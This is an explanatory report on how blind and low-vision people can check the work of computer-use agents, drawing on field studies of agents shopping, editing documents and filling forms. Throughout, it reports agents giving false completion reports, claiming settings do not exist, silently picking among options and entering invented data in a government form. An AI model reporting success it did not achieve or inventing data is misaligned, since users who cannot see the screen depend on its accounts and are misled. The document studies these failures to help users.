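# How blind and low-vision users can check what a computer-use agent has done for them

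## What a blind user can observe while an agent works

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a graphical interface to carry out a request. It reads the screen or page, then clicks, types and scrolls. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all built such systems, and people use them to shop, fill in forms, send messages and edit documents. Blind people have a particular reason to want an agent, because many websites and programs are slow or impossible to use without sight. With an agent, they can give an instruction in a sentence instead of spending a long time looking for the right button. But agents make mistakes that someone has to notice.

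Most agent designs rely on the user watching the screen. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents point, click and type much as sighted people do, so a sighted person can follow along and take over when something goes wrong. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticizes the designers of existing agents for assuming that the user can watch. Blind users cannot, and users with low vision can only partly do so. What they can observe depends on how their assistive software presents the screen, and on how and where the agent runs.

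### Screen readers and magnifiers

A screen reader is software that speaks the contents of an interface or sends them to a braille display, one item at a time. JAWS and NVDA are widely used on Windows, and VoiceOver on Apple devices. The user presses Tab or an arrow key to reach the next item, or a shortcut to jump to the next heading. WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility* compares this to an automated telephone menu, which never reveals all its options at once. Practised listeners often set the speech to 300 words a minute or more, but they still have to work out the page's layout item by item, whereas a sighted person takes it in almost instantly.

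A screen reader works from the accessibility tree rather than the picture on the display. The tree is a structured list of controls, labels and states that a program exposes to screen readers and, often, to agents. When a browser loads a page, it builds an internal model of the page's elements and derives the tree from it. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry can have four properties: a name, such as the text of a link; a role, such as button or list; a description, which adds detail where the name is not enough; and a state, such as whether a checkbox is ticked. A listener who lands on a ticked checkbox might hear "Gift wrap, checkbox, checked". How useful the tree is depends on how well the page is built. Screen readers by default silently skip a picture that has no text alternative, so a listener would not learn of a flavour printed only on the photograph of a can.

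Changes on a page are harder to notice than its contents. A screen reader reads the element under its cursor, and changes elsewhere generally go unannounced, according to the Accessibility Developer Guide's *Screen readers process contents in a linear way using a cursor*. In its example, a screen-reader user loses a session after missing a warning, which a sighted visitor would notice in the top right corner, that the session will expire in a minute. Developers can mark parts of a page so that screen readers announce changes there, but users depend on developers to do this. This is a central difficulty when an agent is working, because its work consists of changes that the user did not make and cannot easily locate.

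W3C's *Accessibility Requirements for People with Low Vision*, a 2016 draft from the web's main standards body, lists reduced sharpness, sensitivity to light, poor contrast perception, loss of part of the visual field and deficient colour vision as forms of low vision, and adds that most people with low vision have several of these. Their needs can conflict, since people with blurred sight usually need large text, while someone with sharp sight but a narrow visual field may prefer small text because more words fit into view.

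Magnification and browser zoom are the most common aids among people with significant low vision, according to WebAIM. A magnifier enlarges part or all of the screen, so the user sees less of it at once. *Designing for people with low vision* (Lloyd, 2026) gives the example of a 1280 by 720 pixel screen with the page zoomed to 400%. It shows as much as a 320 by 180 screen, one-sixteenth of the area. A brief message in a far corner, such as "Added to cart", can appear and vanish outside the enlarged part.

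### The agent's loop

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built OLLA, a computer-use agent for blind users of Windows, and describe how it works in *Are We There Yet?*. At each step, OLLA takes a screenshot and extracts the program's user-interface tree, which holds much the same information as a web page's accessibility tree. It sends both to a language model with the user's command and a record of recent steps. The model returns a brief rationale and one structured action, which specifies what to do, the control to act on, the position on the screen and any text. OLLA performs the action, captures the interface again and repeats the cycle until the model outputs "done". It gives the user audio feedback after every action and at the end.

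Commercial agents follow the same cycle, but they vary in ways that affect how much anyone observes. According to Anthropic's developer instructions, *Computer use tool*, the model can return several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing code, so a single call can contain many actions, loops and conditions. The model then receives a screenshot after a short group of actions and doesn't see the screen in between. Some agents read the structure of the page, which is the kind of information a screen reader uses, as well as the image. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a newer tool for web browsers that does this.

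An agent that can see the screen can check its work, but it may not do so. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome and not to rely only on the model's final answer. In that final answer, the completion report, the agent tells the user what it did and whether it succeeded. A blind user may have only this report to rely on, while a sighted user can also compare it with the screen.

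### One request, four questions

In the field study behind *Morae*, a participant asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water available. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the command "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" on the website of Target, an American retailer. The agent finds the search bar, enters the query, sorts the results by price and takes the top one. Three flavours share the lowest price but have different ratings, and the agent does not mention the other two.

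Suppose the product page also has a pre-ticked box that turns a single purchase into a monthly subscription. The agent leaves it ticked, adds the item and reports that the cheapest sweetened sparkling water is in the cart. The user may now want to know any of four things.

*Did the agent understand the request as the user meant it?* The command specified price and sweetness but not flavour. The cart doesn't help much, because it shows only what the agent chose. The other options were on the results page, which the agent left several steps ago. A user could run the search again, but would first need a reason to suspect that there had been a choice.

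*Did the agent carry out the actions?* The user can settle this by checking whether the water is in the cart. Failures can be hard to detect from the steps alone. Kodandaram and colleagues recorded an agent that had to save a Word document as a PDF. It reached the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. The earlier steps were correct, but they produced no file because the agent missed the committing step, the action that makes a change take effect.

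*Did anything else change?* The subscription is one example of a change the user might miss. The agent did not tick the box, so even a complete list of its actions would not mention it. If the shop has coded the box properly, the accessibility tree records it as ticked, and a screen reader will announce this when the user reaches it. But to find it, the user would have to search the product page for something they had no reason to expect. Agents also make changes that nobody requested. In one Excel trace from the same study, the agent created a new sheet, did not detect that it had finished, and kept creating more. A user who wants to rule out side effects has no obvious place to look, because they would have to compare everything before the task with everything after it.

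*Is the completion report true?* The report about the water is literally true, but it leaves the user unaware of the other flavours and the subscription. Other reports are wrong. In a false completion, the agent reports that the task is done when the result is wrong, partial or missing. An agent can also wrongly report that a task can't be done. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, an agent asked to set custom margins in Word failed to find the setting and reported that no matching option existed. A user who believes that gives up on something Word can do.

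### Where the agent runs

A blind user can check any of this without help only if the screen reader can read the interface, which depends on whose computer the agent is operating. In the *Morae* field study, the agent was an extension to the participant's own Chrome browser, so the participant could inspect the page it had changed, moving through the cart line by line. OLLA was installed on participants' own Windows machines, so they could inspect desktop programs in the same way. This kind of inspection is imperfect on the web, where many pages load content only after the visitor scrolls or opens a menu, so the accessibility tree may be incomplete at any given moment.

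Peng and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator with blind and low-vision participants in 2025. Operator worked in a remote browser and showed the user a live stream of screenshots with text updates. The screenshots had no accessibility tree for a screen reader to read. Participants found Operator easy to instruct at first, but they had difficulty verifying outcomes themselves and so had to trust it more.

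Software can turn the images back into something readable. *HIDAgent* (2026) includes a prototype that continually captures the screen of another device, uses a recognition program to identify the buttons and text in each image, and builds an accessible web page from the result. Clicks and typing on that page go back to the device. The copy can occasionally be out of date, as could happen with older screen readers that relied on a periodically refreshed model of the page. The recognition program can also make mistakes, which would leave the user checking the agent's work against an inaccurate copy.

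Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to run agents in an isolated virtual machine, container or browser, partly because text on a web page can contain instructions that hijack the agent. The advice is sound, but it means the user's screen reader can't read the agent's screen unless developers add a way for it to do so. A product could in principle send the remote page's accessibility tree along with the picture. If the agent was signed in to the user's own Target account, the user may also be able to open the same cart on their own device and check whether the water is there, although the cart wouldn't show what the other flavours were.

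Magnifier users can enlarge streamed pictures, because a magnifier enlarges whatever is on the display. But W3C notes that text settings do not enlarge text inside images, so users who rely on bigger type or rearranged columns cannot apply those settings to a stream.

### Verification asymmetry

Verification asymmetry means that the agent can observe more of its work than the user can, and that checking the work takes more effort for a blind user than for a sighted one. The difference in what they can observe is clearest with a remote browser, where the agent receives the screen but a screen-reader user gets a picture that their software cannot read. Running the agent on the user's own machine narrows that gap, but checking still takes a blind user more effort. A sighted shopper can glance along a row to see that three flavours have the same price, while a screen-reader user has to listen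 to the name, size, rating and price of each product in turn and remember them. In recordings by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, blind and low-vision participants took 2.28 times as long as sighted participants on the same everyday tasks. That figure covers whole tasks, not just the checks.

The effort of checking matters because people delegate to save effort. If checking the cart takes as long as filling it, the agent has saved nothing, and a user may reasonably let a few dollars' worth of water go unchecked while insisting on checking a bank transfer. Any unchecked mistake then stands, just as it would if checking had been impossible. An agent can make checking much easier by mentioning, in one sentence, that three flavours cost the same. But the user is then relying on the agent's own report, and independent evidence usually takes longer to collect.

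People with low vision face a different asymmetry. They can often confirm a detail by eye once they have found it, but it is hard to know where to point the magnifier. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues illustrated this indirectly by restricting an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to a view magnified to 150%. Its success rate on 60 everyday tasks fell from 78.3% to 28.3%. Magnifier users have years of practice that the model lacked, so this result doesn't measure how well people do, but it does suggest how much ordinary layouts rely on a view of the whole screen. Direct evidence is scarcer. Kodandaram and colleagues recruited only blind people who rely on screen readers, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues excluded their one participant who used both a screen reader and a magnifier from their analysis of how blind and low-vision people interact.

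## Recordings of blind people using agents in everyday work

Two studies recorded blind people using agents for their own tasks on their own computers, one for a week and the other for three weeks. In a third, two researchers watched a man with low vision use a browser agent for a single session. The three studies had only 13 participants in total, but the two longer ones logged almost 1,900 commands, with a screenshot at every step, so the researchers could compare what the agent reported with what it had done.

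### How often a report of completion was true

Peng and colleagues gave four people a browser agent to use for a week. Two were totally blind and two were legally blind, which can include having some sight. They were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, and none had used an agent before. The agent was a modified version of the open-source TaxyAI. It ran on a GPT-4 model that received a simplified copy of the page's code with each screenshot. Participants could read a numbered list of the agent's steps and reasoning.

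They issued 638 commands. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments, 12 were questions about what a program could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on Target's website. The remaining 576 were feasible tasks on 40 sites and services, including shops, travel sites, calendars, email and document editors. The agent reported that it had finished 484 of them, or 84%. Two annotators then used the logs and screenshots to work out what had happened in each case.

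| What the annotators found | Tasks | Share of the 484 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| The agent carried out the task wrongly | 113 | 23% |
| The command lacked details, and the agent left fields empty or at their defaults | 107 | 22% |
| Several options fitted the command, and the agent picked one | 75 | 15% |

When the agent reported that a task was done, it was therefore right 39% of the time. Of the 576 feasible tasks, 387 did not end correctly, and the agent reported success on all but 92 of those. A user who relied on the agent to report failures would have heard about fewer than one in four.

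The 39% figure depends on a strict definition of accuracy. The annotators classed the sparkling water order as inaccurate because the user had not chosen the flavour, but a shopper who doesn't care about flavour would consider the task done. Counting all 75 cases of that kind as successes raises the share of accurate reports to 55%. Also counting the 107 cases with missing details would raise it to 77%, but that is too generous, because few travellers would be happy with some of the choices the agent made. When booking a flight from San Francisco to Austin, for example, it accepted the site's default date, travel class and number of passengers without asking.

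Even on the most generous count, almost a quarter of the reports were clear false completions. In one, the agent put an item in the cart as the cheapest without sorting the results by price. The annotators agreed closely on whether a task had succeeded, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement) on the first 100 commands, which they labelled together. They agreed somewhat less, at 0.82, on whether the agent had needed more input from the user.

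### Choices the users did not know they had

After the week, Peng and colleagues reviewed six tasks with each participant, three that involved an ambiguous choice and three that did not. In 95% of the ambiguous situations, the participant had not known that there was more than one valid option. One participant, a totally blind woman, said that without the interview she would never have learned that several products had the same price. Most of the exceptions were cases where participants had left out something important, such as the time of a meeting, and the agent had used the default.

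The exact percentage deserves little weight. Six tasks each makes 24, of which 12 were ambiguous, and 95% of 12 is not a whole number. The researchers may have counted individual choices within tasks. The sample is very small either way, but the result is so lopsided that it is hard to dismiss. The agent was instructed to ask for approval before the last step of a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not to ask before adding items to a cart, which is when it chose the flavour. In response, Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses at such choices.

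Participants were nonetheless enthusiastic about delegating. On the interview tasks, they took an average of 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, which helps explain why someone might want an agent that is so often wrong.

The time saved, just under three minutes per task, is also roughly how long a user could spend checking the result before losing the saving. Peng and colleagues do not say whether the 42 seconds included any checking, so the actual figure could be larger or smaller.

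Participants could use the list of steps to read back what the agent had done, but the list seldom made clear whether an action had worked, and several tasks looked complete when the agent had failed. Participants struggled to tell when or how the agent had finished, even after the researchers had explained how it worked. One participant, a software engineer, said he lost track of what was required when a form had many fields, and wanted a list of outstanding items to review. Others asked for spoken or written cues during the task and an explicit confirmation at the end.

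### Failures that are hard to hear

Kodandaram and colleagues ran a longer study with desktop programs, in which eight blind people aged 24 to 68 used OLLA for three weeks. Half used JAWS and half NVDA, and they ranged from self-described beginners to experts. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, mostly to edit documents and spreadsheets, change settings and navigate interfaces. The researchers encouraged them to issue at least ten commands a day, so the total does not show how much people would use an agent unprompted.

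Four annotators did each task themselves to find the necessary steps, then judged the agent's attempt. OLLA, running on GPT-5, succeeded on 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 (34.3%) and failed on 166 (13.2%). In the partly completed attempts, it completed an average of 68% of the necessary steps before going wrong.

These near-misses are hard for a listener to notice. The user could hear a series of correct steps in OLLA's audio feedback and nothing to indicate that one was missing.

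In 89 of the 431 partial completions, the agent dropped a constraint the user had specified. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, it sometimes changed only the font. When asked for a footer with the page number centred, it put the number on the right. Screen readers usually speak a document's text without its formatting unless the user asks for it, so the document would sound the same whether or not the agent had changed the size.

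In a related group of 68 attempts, the agent chose a standard option instead of the one requested, such as the first pie chart on the menu when the user wanted a 3D one. The user would find a chart, as expected, and could miss that it was the wrong type. Formulas carry a similar risk. When a user wanted the average of cells B2 to B10, the agent sometimes entered an incomplete or incorrect formula. If the formula covers the wrong range, the cell can still contain a plausible number, and the user would have to read the formula to discover the mistake.

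An agent can also report success after applying the wrong colour. In Peng and colleagues' field study, one participant wanted a slide with a light purple background, their favourite colour from when they could see. The researchers later tested OpenAI's Operator by asking it to change a slide's background to purple. It turned the slide light blue and reported success.

In the unfinished PDF export, the agent missed the final Save, but every step before it would have sounded right. This is one of the easier failures to check, because the user can look for the file in its folder. But they may not look until they need to send it to someone.

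*Stopping too early or too late.* Another 76 partial completions went wrong because the agent did not recognize when to stop. Sometimes it stopped before finishing, and at other times it needlessly repeated an action, such as adding sheets to an Excel workbook. A user might hear the repetition as it happens, but would find it hard to tell whether the task required it. Afterwards, the requested sheet is there, and the user would notice the extra ones only by going through the tabs.

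OLLA wrongly told a user that Word had no matching option for custom margins. Inspecting the document would not have helped, because nothing in it had changed. The user could test the claim only by searching Word's menus, which is the work they had wanted to avoid. Such false reports may be most likely where users are least able to contradict them. In 128 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts, the agent failed to find a control that it could reach only through an intermediate menu or dialog. For example, when a user asked for a 15 by 15 table, it stopped at the largest size on the visible grid instead of opening the dialog for custom tables. Such controls are often hard to find with a screen reader too.

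Users also can't easily learn which results to trust, because reliability varied between programs. GPT-5 succeeded on 65% of commands in Calculator and 60% in Outlook, but only 44% in Excel and 35% in OneNote. This was partly because the agent sometimes followed a familiar procedure that didn't match the interface, such as applying Word's menus to OneNote. A user who trusted it with a task in Word could find that the same request failed in another program.

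Kodandaram and colleagues did not count how often OLLA said it had finished a task when it had not, so their study has no equivalent of the 39% figure. The nearest comparison is of success rates. GPT-5 succeeded on 52.5% of commands, while Peng and colleagues' agent correctly completed 33% of feasible tasks. Much of that gap could come from differences between websites and desktop programs, or from Peng and colleagues' strict treatment of ambiguous requests.

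The researchers later ran the same commands through four other models, starting each time from a fresh copy of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 48.5% of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on 43.9%, and two smaller open models, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL, on 39.8% and 37.9%. GPT-5's lead over Claude was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Outright failures ranged from 13% of commands with GPT-5 to 29% with Qwen3-VL, but each of the five models partially completed 33% to 35% of commands. Partial completions therefore made up 72% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts, compared with 54% of Qwen3-VL's. If newer models continue this pattern, they will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be partial completions, which are hard to notice.

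### A user with some sight

There is much less evidence on low vision. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes one session with a 31-year-old computer engineer who is blind in his right eye and has less than 1/20 vision in his left, with a visual field below 3%. He normally enlarges the screen and inverts its colours, and does not use speech software. In late May 2026 he tried Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, and controlled it by voice.

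He had to find and configure a product on a commercial website and fill in a form on a government portal. Comet made a serious mistake in each task. It chose one of the product's options without telling him that there was a choice, which is the same problem as with the sparkling water, but with a different agent and a user who can see a little. It also entered invented data in the government form without asking him to confirm it. This is worse, because people who submit a government form are normally responsible for its contents.

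Colazzo and Anzillotti do not say whether the man noticed these errors himself or learned of them from the researchers. With such a narrow field of view, he would probably have had to bring each box of the form into view separately to read it. He could see the coloured animation that Comet displays around the page while the agent is working. During one long delay, he inferred from the animation and his knowledge of AI that the system had not stalled, but he could not tell what it was doing. Comet gave no sound or other non-visual signal during the delay, so someone with no sight would not have known whether it was still working. He remained optimistic about the technology, and particularly liked being able to ask for more or less detail in conversation.

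### Who and what the recordings leave out

These thirteen people are not a representative sample. Peng and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, Kodandaram and colleagues began with people who had joined their earlier accessibility studies, and the one person in the Comet study knew a great deal about AI. The thousands of logged steps do not make up for the small number of participants. Kodandaram and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 49.8% to 55.3% for GPT-5's success rate, but they calculated it as if each command were independent. Eight people issued all 1,258 commands, which covered only 304 distinct tasks, and many were variations on the same request. GPT-5's success rate could easily fall outside that range with another eight people who had different habits and work.

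Participants also chose what to delegate, and some kept OLLA away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped giving it the kinds of task that had gone wrong before. After trouble with advanced formatting in Word, they avoided similar work in OneNote. Avoiding tasks the agent did badly would have raised its success rate. It may also have made GPT-5 look better than it should in the comparison with other models, since participants were avoiding GPT-5's weaknesses and not those of Claude or Gemini.

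The effect of leaving out banking is harder to guess, but an unnoticed error there could be especially costly. The interviews suggest that participants would first have wanted a say in important actions. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," said a 68-year-old woman who uses JAWS. Participants also wanted an agent that could explain a screen before acting on it, or identify what had changed afterwards, without necessarily taking over the task.

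Neither of the longer studies measured how often participants caught a mistake, which is a more basic limitation. The published error rates come from annotators who could study screenshots at leisure, so they don't measure users' ability to detect errors. After each task, OLLA's users could complete a short survey that asked, among other things, how the task had turned out. Kodandaram and colleagues used the answers to guide their interviews but did not publish a comparison with the annotators' verdicts. Such a comparison would show how many failures blind users notice in ordinary use. The interviews in Peng and colleagues' study come closest to showing this, but they covered only a handful of tasks and mainly concerned overlooked choices.

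### What newer models change

All the agents in these recordings used models that their makers have since replaced or improved. Anthropic announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), and OpenAI's latest model is GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores available for recent models come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically marked tasks, not from blind users' own work.

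OSWorld-Verified, the best-known benchmark for short tasks, uses everyday programs such as a browser, an email client and an office suite. Its tasks typically take a person a couple of minutes. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, but the same model succeeded on only 48.5% of the commands from the diary study. Some of that difference may come from OLLA, which gave every model the same prompt and action format, whether or not they suited it. Kodandaram and colleagues also point out that benchmarks use well-formed instructions and carefully prepared starting conditions, which people's own requests lack.

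Scores have risen since. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) has Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. On the diary study's commands, it would probably succeed less often than that, but more than 52.5% of the time. Even at 86%, a person who delegated ten tasks a day would average more than one failure a day.

Agents are much less reliable on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and respond to a new email that arrives partway through. At the benchmark's release in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

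The agents failed for reasons similar to those in the recordings. They could operate the controls well enough, but they lost track of constraints, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped verification. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports more recent scores on this benchmark of 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are partial scores on a subset of tasks that run without internet access. The partial score is the average credit per task, whereas the binary score counts only tasks with full credit (*RSIAgent*, 2026). An agent that finishes one of two tasks and half of the other gets a partial score of 75% and a binary score of 50%. The binary score is more useful to someone who would struggle to find what the agent left unfinished.

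By that stricter measure, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% as of September 1, about twice the best result from June. However, OpenAI notes that Anthropic's published evaluation of Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so some of the increase may not reflect a better agent. Agents also still struggle with office work in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on actual work from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

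Current agents would probably make far fewer of the simple execution errors that accounted for 113 of the 484 reports of completion in the browser study. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in the 182 cases where the user had left something unspecified. A more capable agent can sort by price correctly and still choose a flavour without telling the user about the others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, but a high score on well-specified tasks is not evidence that it does.

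Users also have less incentive to check results as agents improve. A user has good reason to verify every result from an agent that fails on half its tasks, but if the agent fails on one in seven, six out of seven checks will find nothing wrong.

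## How blind people check what a computer or an AI tells them

The recordings of agents at work do not show how many mistakes the users caught. The closest evidence comes from blind people doing computer tasks themselves, working with AI on spreadsheets and code, or using apps that describe photographs. They have long practice at working out whether something they cannot see is right. Some of their methods would also work on an agent, but others depend on being able to try again.

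### Checking one's own actions

For the A11y-CUA dataset, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing the same 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as putting a 10-inch frying pan in an online cart or making a bar chart in Excel. The blind and low-vision participants averaged 211 seconds per task and succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 92 seconds and 99% for the sighted participants.

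Finding the right control accounted for much of the blind and low-vision group's extra work, since 72% of their keystrokes were Tab or an arrow key. They also checked more, regularly confirming which window or pane was active before acting, waiting for the screen reader to finish speaking, and then repeating the action to make sure it had worked. Sighted participants rarely did this because they could see the result at once. From the recordings, the researchers concluded that this routine slowed people down but led to fewer premature or incorrect actions. The average times include both checking and navigation, so it is unclear how much of the two-minute difference came from checking. Participants may also be somewhat faster at home, because they worked remotely on the researchers' laptops, where two of them found that their custom shortcuts failed.

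Participants listened for words such as "Saved", "Submitted" or "Added to cart". If a step had gone wrong, they tried to reselect the item or redo the last step. It helped that they knew what they had just done. Switching programs often reset the screen reader's position, so they had to work out where they were before continuing. They succeeded on 66% of tasks that combined several programs, compared with 94% of tasks that involved system operations such as moving files. Someone who takes over from an agent is likely to find it even harder to recover from errors and find their place, because they performed none of the steps that led to the current screen.

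Repeating an action is a safe test only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Opening a folder again does no harm, but pressing Space again on a ticked checkbox unticks it, and pressing Pay again may charge the user twice. Asking an agent to repeat a step carries the same risk.

Listening for a confirmation is a better habit to carry over, as long as the user hears it from the program itself. In the same study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 often completed every step except the last one, such as clicking Save or Apply. The agent might still report that it had saved the file, but a user listening to the program could notice that "Saved" never came.

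### Checking an AI's work in a spreadsheet

In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind screen-reader users checking work that an AI had done for them. In sessions of about two hours, participants either analysed inflation figures for 162 countries or edited a marksheet for 100 students. The work included making charts, writing formulas and colouring cells by value. Participants used their own screen reader and their preferred AI tool, most often ChatGPT.

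All 12 participants checked the results, and all said they never fully trusted AI output. They sorted columns, searched for values, filtered cells by colour and inspected individual cells with the screen reader. They also compared the results with what they already knew about the data. They questioned the AI that had done the work, asked to see its code or reasoning, or started a new chat so that its earlier answer would not influence the next one. Nine gave the output to a different AI, especially when it was visual. All but one said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work.

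Even so, participants missed about half of the visual errors. The researchers observed 18 errors, of which 15 were visual, such as missing charts, wrong data points, duplicated legends and incorrect cell colours. With so few visual errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. It is also hard to tell how many errors participants missed because of blindness, since sighted people overlook mistakes in charts too and the study had no sighted comparison group.

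The missed errors are still informative because these participants were looking for errors. A screen reader can read a formula aloud, but a chart has no cells to step through, so participants often had to rely on another AI's description of it. Some description tools worked from a screenshot and could not detect mistakes in parts of the sheet that were off the screen, so more checking of the same kind would not have helped.

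Perera and colleagues also found that participants placed more trust in tools that were accessible and had a good reputation. One acknowledged going along with a tool when its data was wrong. This is a problem for designers because people need accessible output to check anything without sight, but a reply that reads smoothly in JAWS may also leave them less inclined to check it. Ten of the 12 participants said the AI's explanation of its reasoning gave them more confidence, although screen readers often skipped the control that revealed it. Confidence is useful only if it is higher when the answer is right, and an explanation from the model that made a mistake may repeat it.

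### Reviewing an assistant's changes to code

Coding assistants are closer to computer-use agents, because they change files and run commands. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 screen-reader users, 13 of them totally blind, who worked with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into a code editor. In Agent mode, Copilot plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. In Ask mode, it answers questions and proposes code, but changes a file only after the user confirms.

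In the first session, participants had about an hour for a realistic task, such as fixing a faulty calculator program or adding features to a chat server. They spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing Copilot's responses, compared with 7.5 minutes writing and setting up their instructions. Reviewing took almost a third of their active working time, more than any other activity, even though code is plain text and suits a screen reader better than most web pages do.

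Participants followed the changes by moving between several presentations of the same material. On average, they read the code in the editor 2.1 times before accepting it and 2.6 times afterwards, and opened a plain-text version of Copilot's reply 3.4 times. They also went back through the list of messages. Six of the 16 asked Copilot to assess the work, for example whether its tests covered everything. Participants also had Copilot run the code or write tests for it. Running a program on test data is a strong check because it shows what the code does, whatever the assistant reported. Few of the tasks people give a computer-use agent can be tried out this way first.

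It was harder to know when a review was complete. One participant said of Agent mode, "I'm never sure if I've checked everything", and was particularly unsure when it had changed several blocks of code. The status notifications also left him unsure which step it was on. He preferred to select a piece of code and request a small change, because the editor then automatically showed the old and new versions for comparison, which limited how much he had to search. A user checking an agent's work for side effects also can't easily tell when they have checked everything.

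Participants' habits changed over the following two weeks. In the first session, they used Agent mode 72 times and Ask mode 22 times. At the end, 12 of the 15 people in the follow-up said they often used Ask mode, and ten said they often used Agent mode. The comparison is rough because the first figures count uses while the later ones are self-reports, and because the researchers had encouraged participants to try new features at first. But participants' explanations fit a growing wish for control. One liked to discuss the plan in Ask mode before letting Copilot touch his files. Reviewing a plan is quicker than reviewing the finished work and can expose a misunderstanding early, although it can't show whether the assistant will carry out the plan correctly.

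Another participant, a blind developer who had previously worked mainly on code with no visual component, used Copilot to build screen layouts. He asked it to check its own code, sent it screenshots of the result and read through the code himself. Once he was confident, he asked a sighted colleague to look. The colleague suggested changes that his own checks had missed, and he made them.

### Knowledge, touch and fixed facts

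Interviews in *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) cover a wider range of everyday checks. The 26 participants, all but one of them totally blind, discussed apps that read text aloud or describe what a phone's camera sees. Many used these apps mainly when they already had some idea of the answer. One person tried Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI model to describe photographs, in a bar they knew well. The app listed tequila brands they were certain the bar did not sell.

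Familiarity with a tool's mistakes also helps. When an app reads the end of a web address as "dot corn", an experienced listener knows it should be "dot com". But this works only for errors that sound wrong. Microsoft's Seeing AI gave another participant a deadline of October 1 for some paperwork. The date on the document was "10/01", meaning January 10, but the app's reading was also plausible. If the app had read out the numbers, the participant could have considered both meanings. An agent's completion report can make an error hard to notice in the same way when it gives the agent's interpretation instead of the words on the page.

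Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) point out in *More Than Just Access* that people often turn to AI because they don't know the answer, which is when they have the least knowledge to check it against. The 19 blind and low-vision people interviewed for the paper found AI output easiest to verify when they already knew the subject.

Blind people can check some answers with their other senses. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues told tins apart by shaking them and recognized a shirt by its fabric when an app gave the wrong colour. One app suggested that a package contained ice pops or ice cream bars, but the package's owner could feel that it was corn on the cob. Touch can't confirm what is in an online cart, though it may reveal a mistake when the order arrives.

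Other people look for a fact that does not depend on the AI's interpretation. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scans the barcode on a can before asking an AI to describe it. If the barcode identifies the can as beans, the description should mention beans. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the AI's answer if it is the same three times. This test can expose a mistake caused by glare or an awkward angle, but it is weaker because the same model interprets every photograph and may make the same mistake each time.

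One participant in these interviews, who worked in a school, asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone so that their family could reach them in an emergency. The participant tested the answer directly by calling the number and reached the school counsellor, so the number was wrong. The call took little effort, and the participant made it before giving the number to anyone who would depend on it.

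### Choosing when to check

Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, found that blind users of AI decided whether to verify an answer based on the context, the stakes, how easy the answer was to verify and how believable it was. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed would double-check anything about medicine but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi.

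This is a sensible way to save effort, but it has two weaknesses. First, believability is a poor guide, because AI models' wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Second, Dey and colleagues note that a person who uses AI only for unimportant matters must be able to tell beforehand what will turn out to be important. That is harder with an agent than with a photograph. For example, buying a bottle of sparkling water seems unimportant, but if the agent leaves a subscription box ticked, the shop will charge for it every month.

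There is little sign that people's accuracy ratings reflect how often mistakes harm them. The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,735 adults who used AI, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 368 were blind or had low vision. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of people who used AI to describe images considered the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to rate these descriptions "mostly accurate" (56% compared with 46%), but less likely to give automatic captions that rating (51% compared with 59%). The researchers suggest that disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in visual descriptions.

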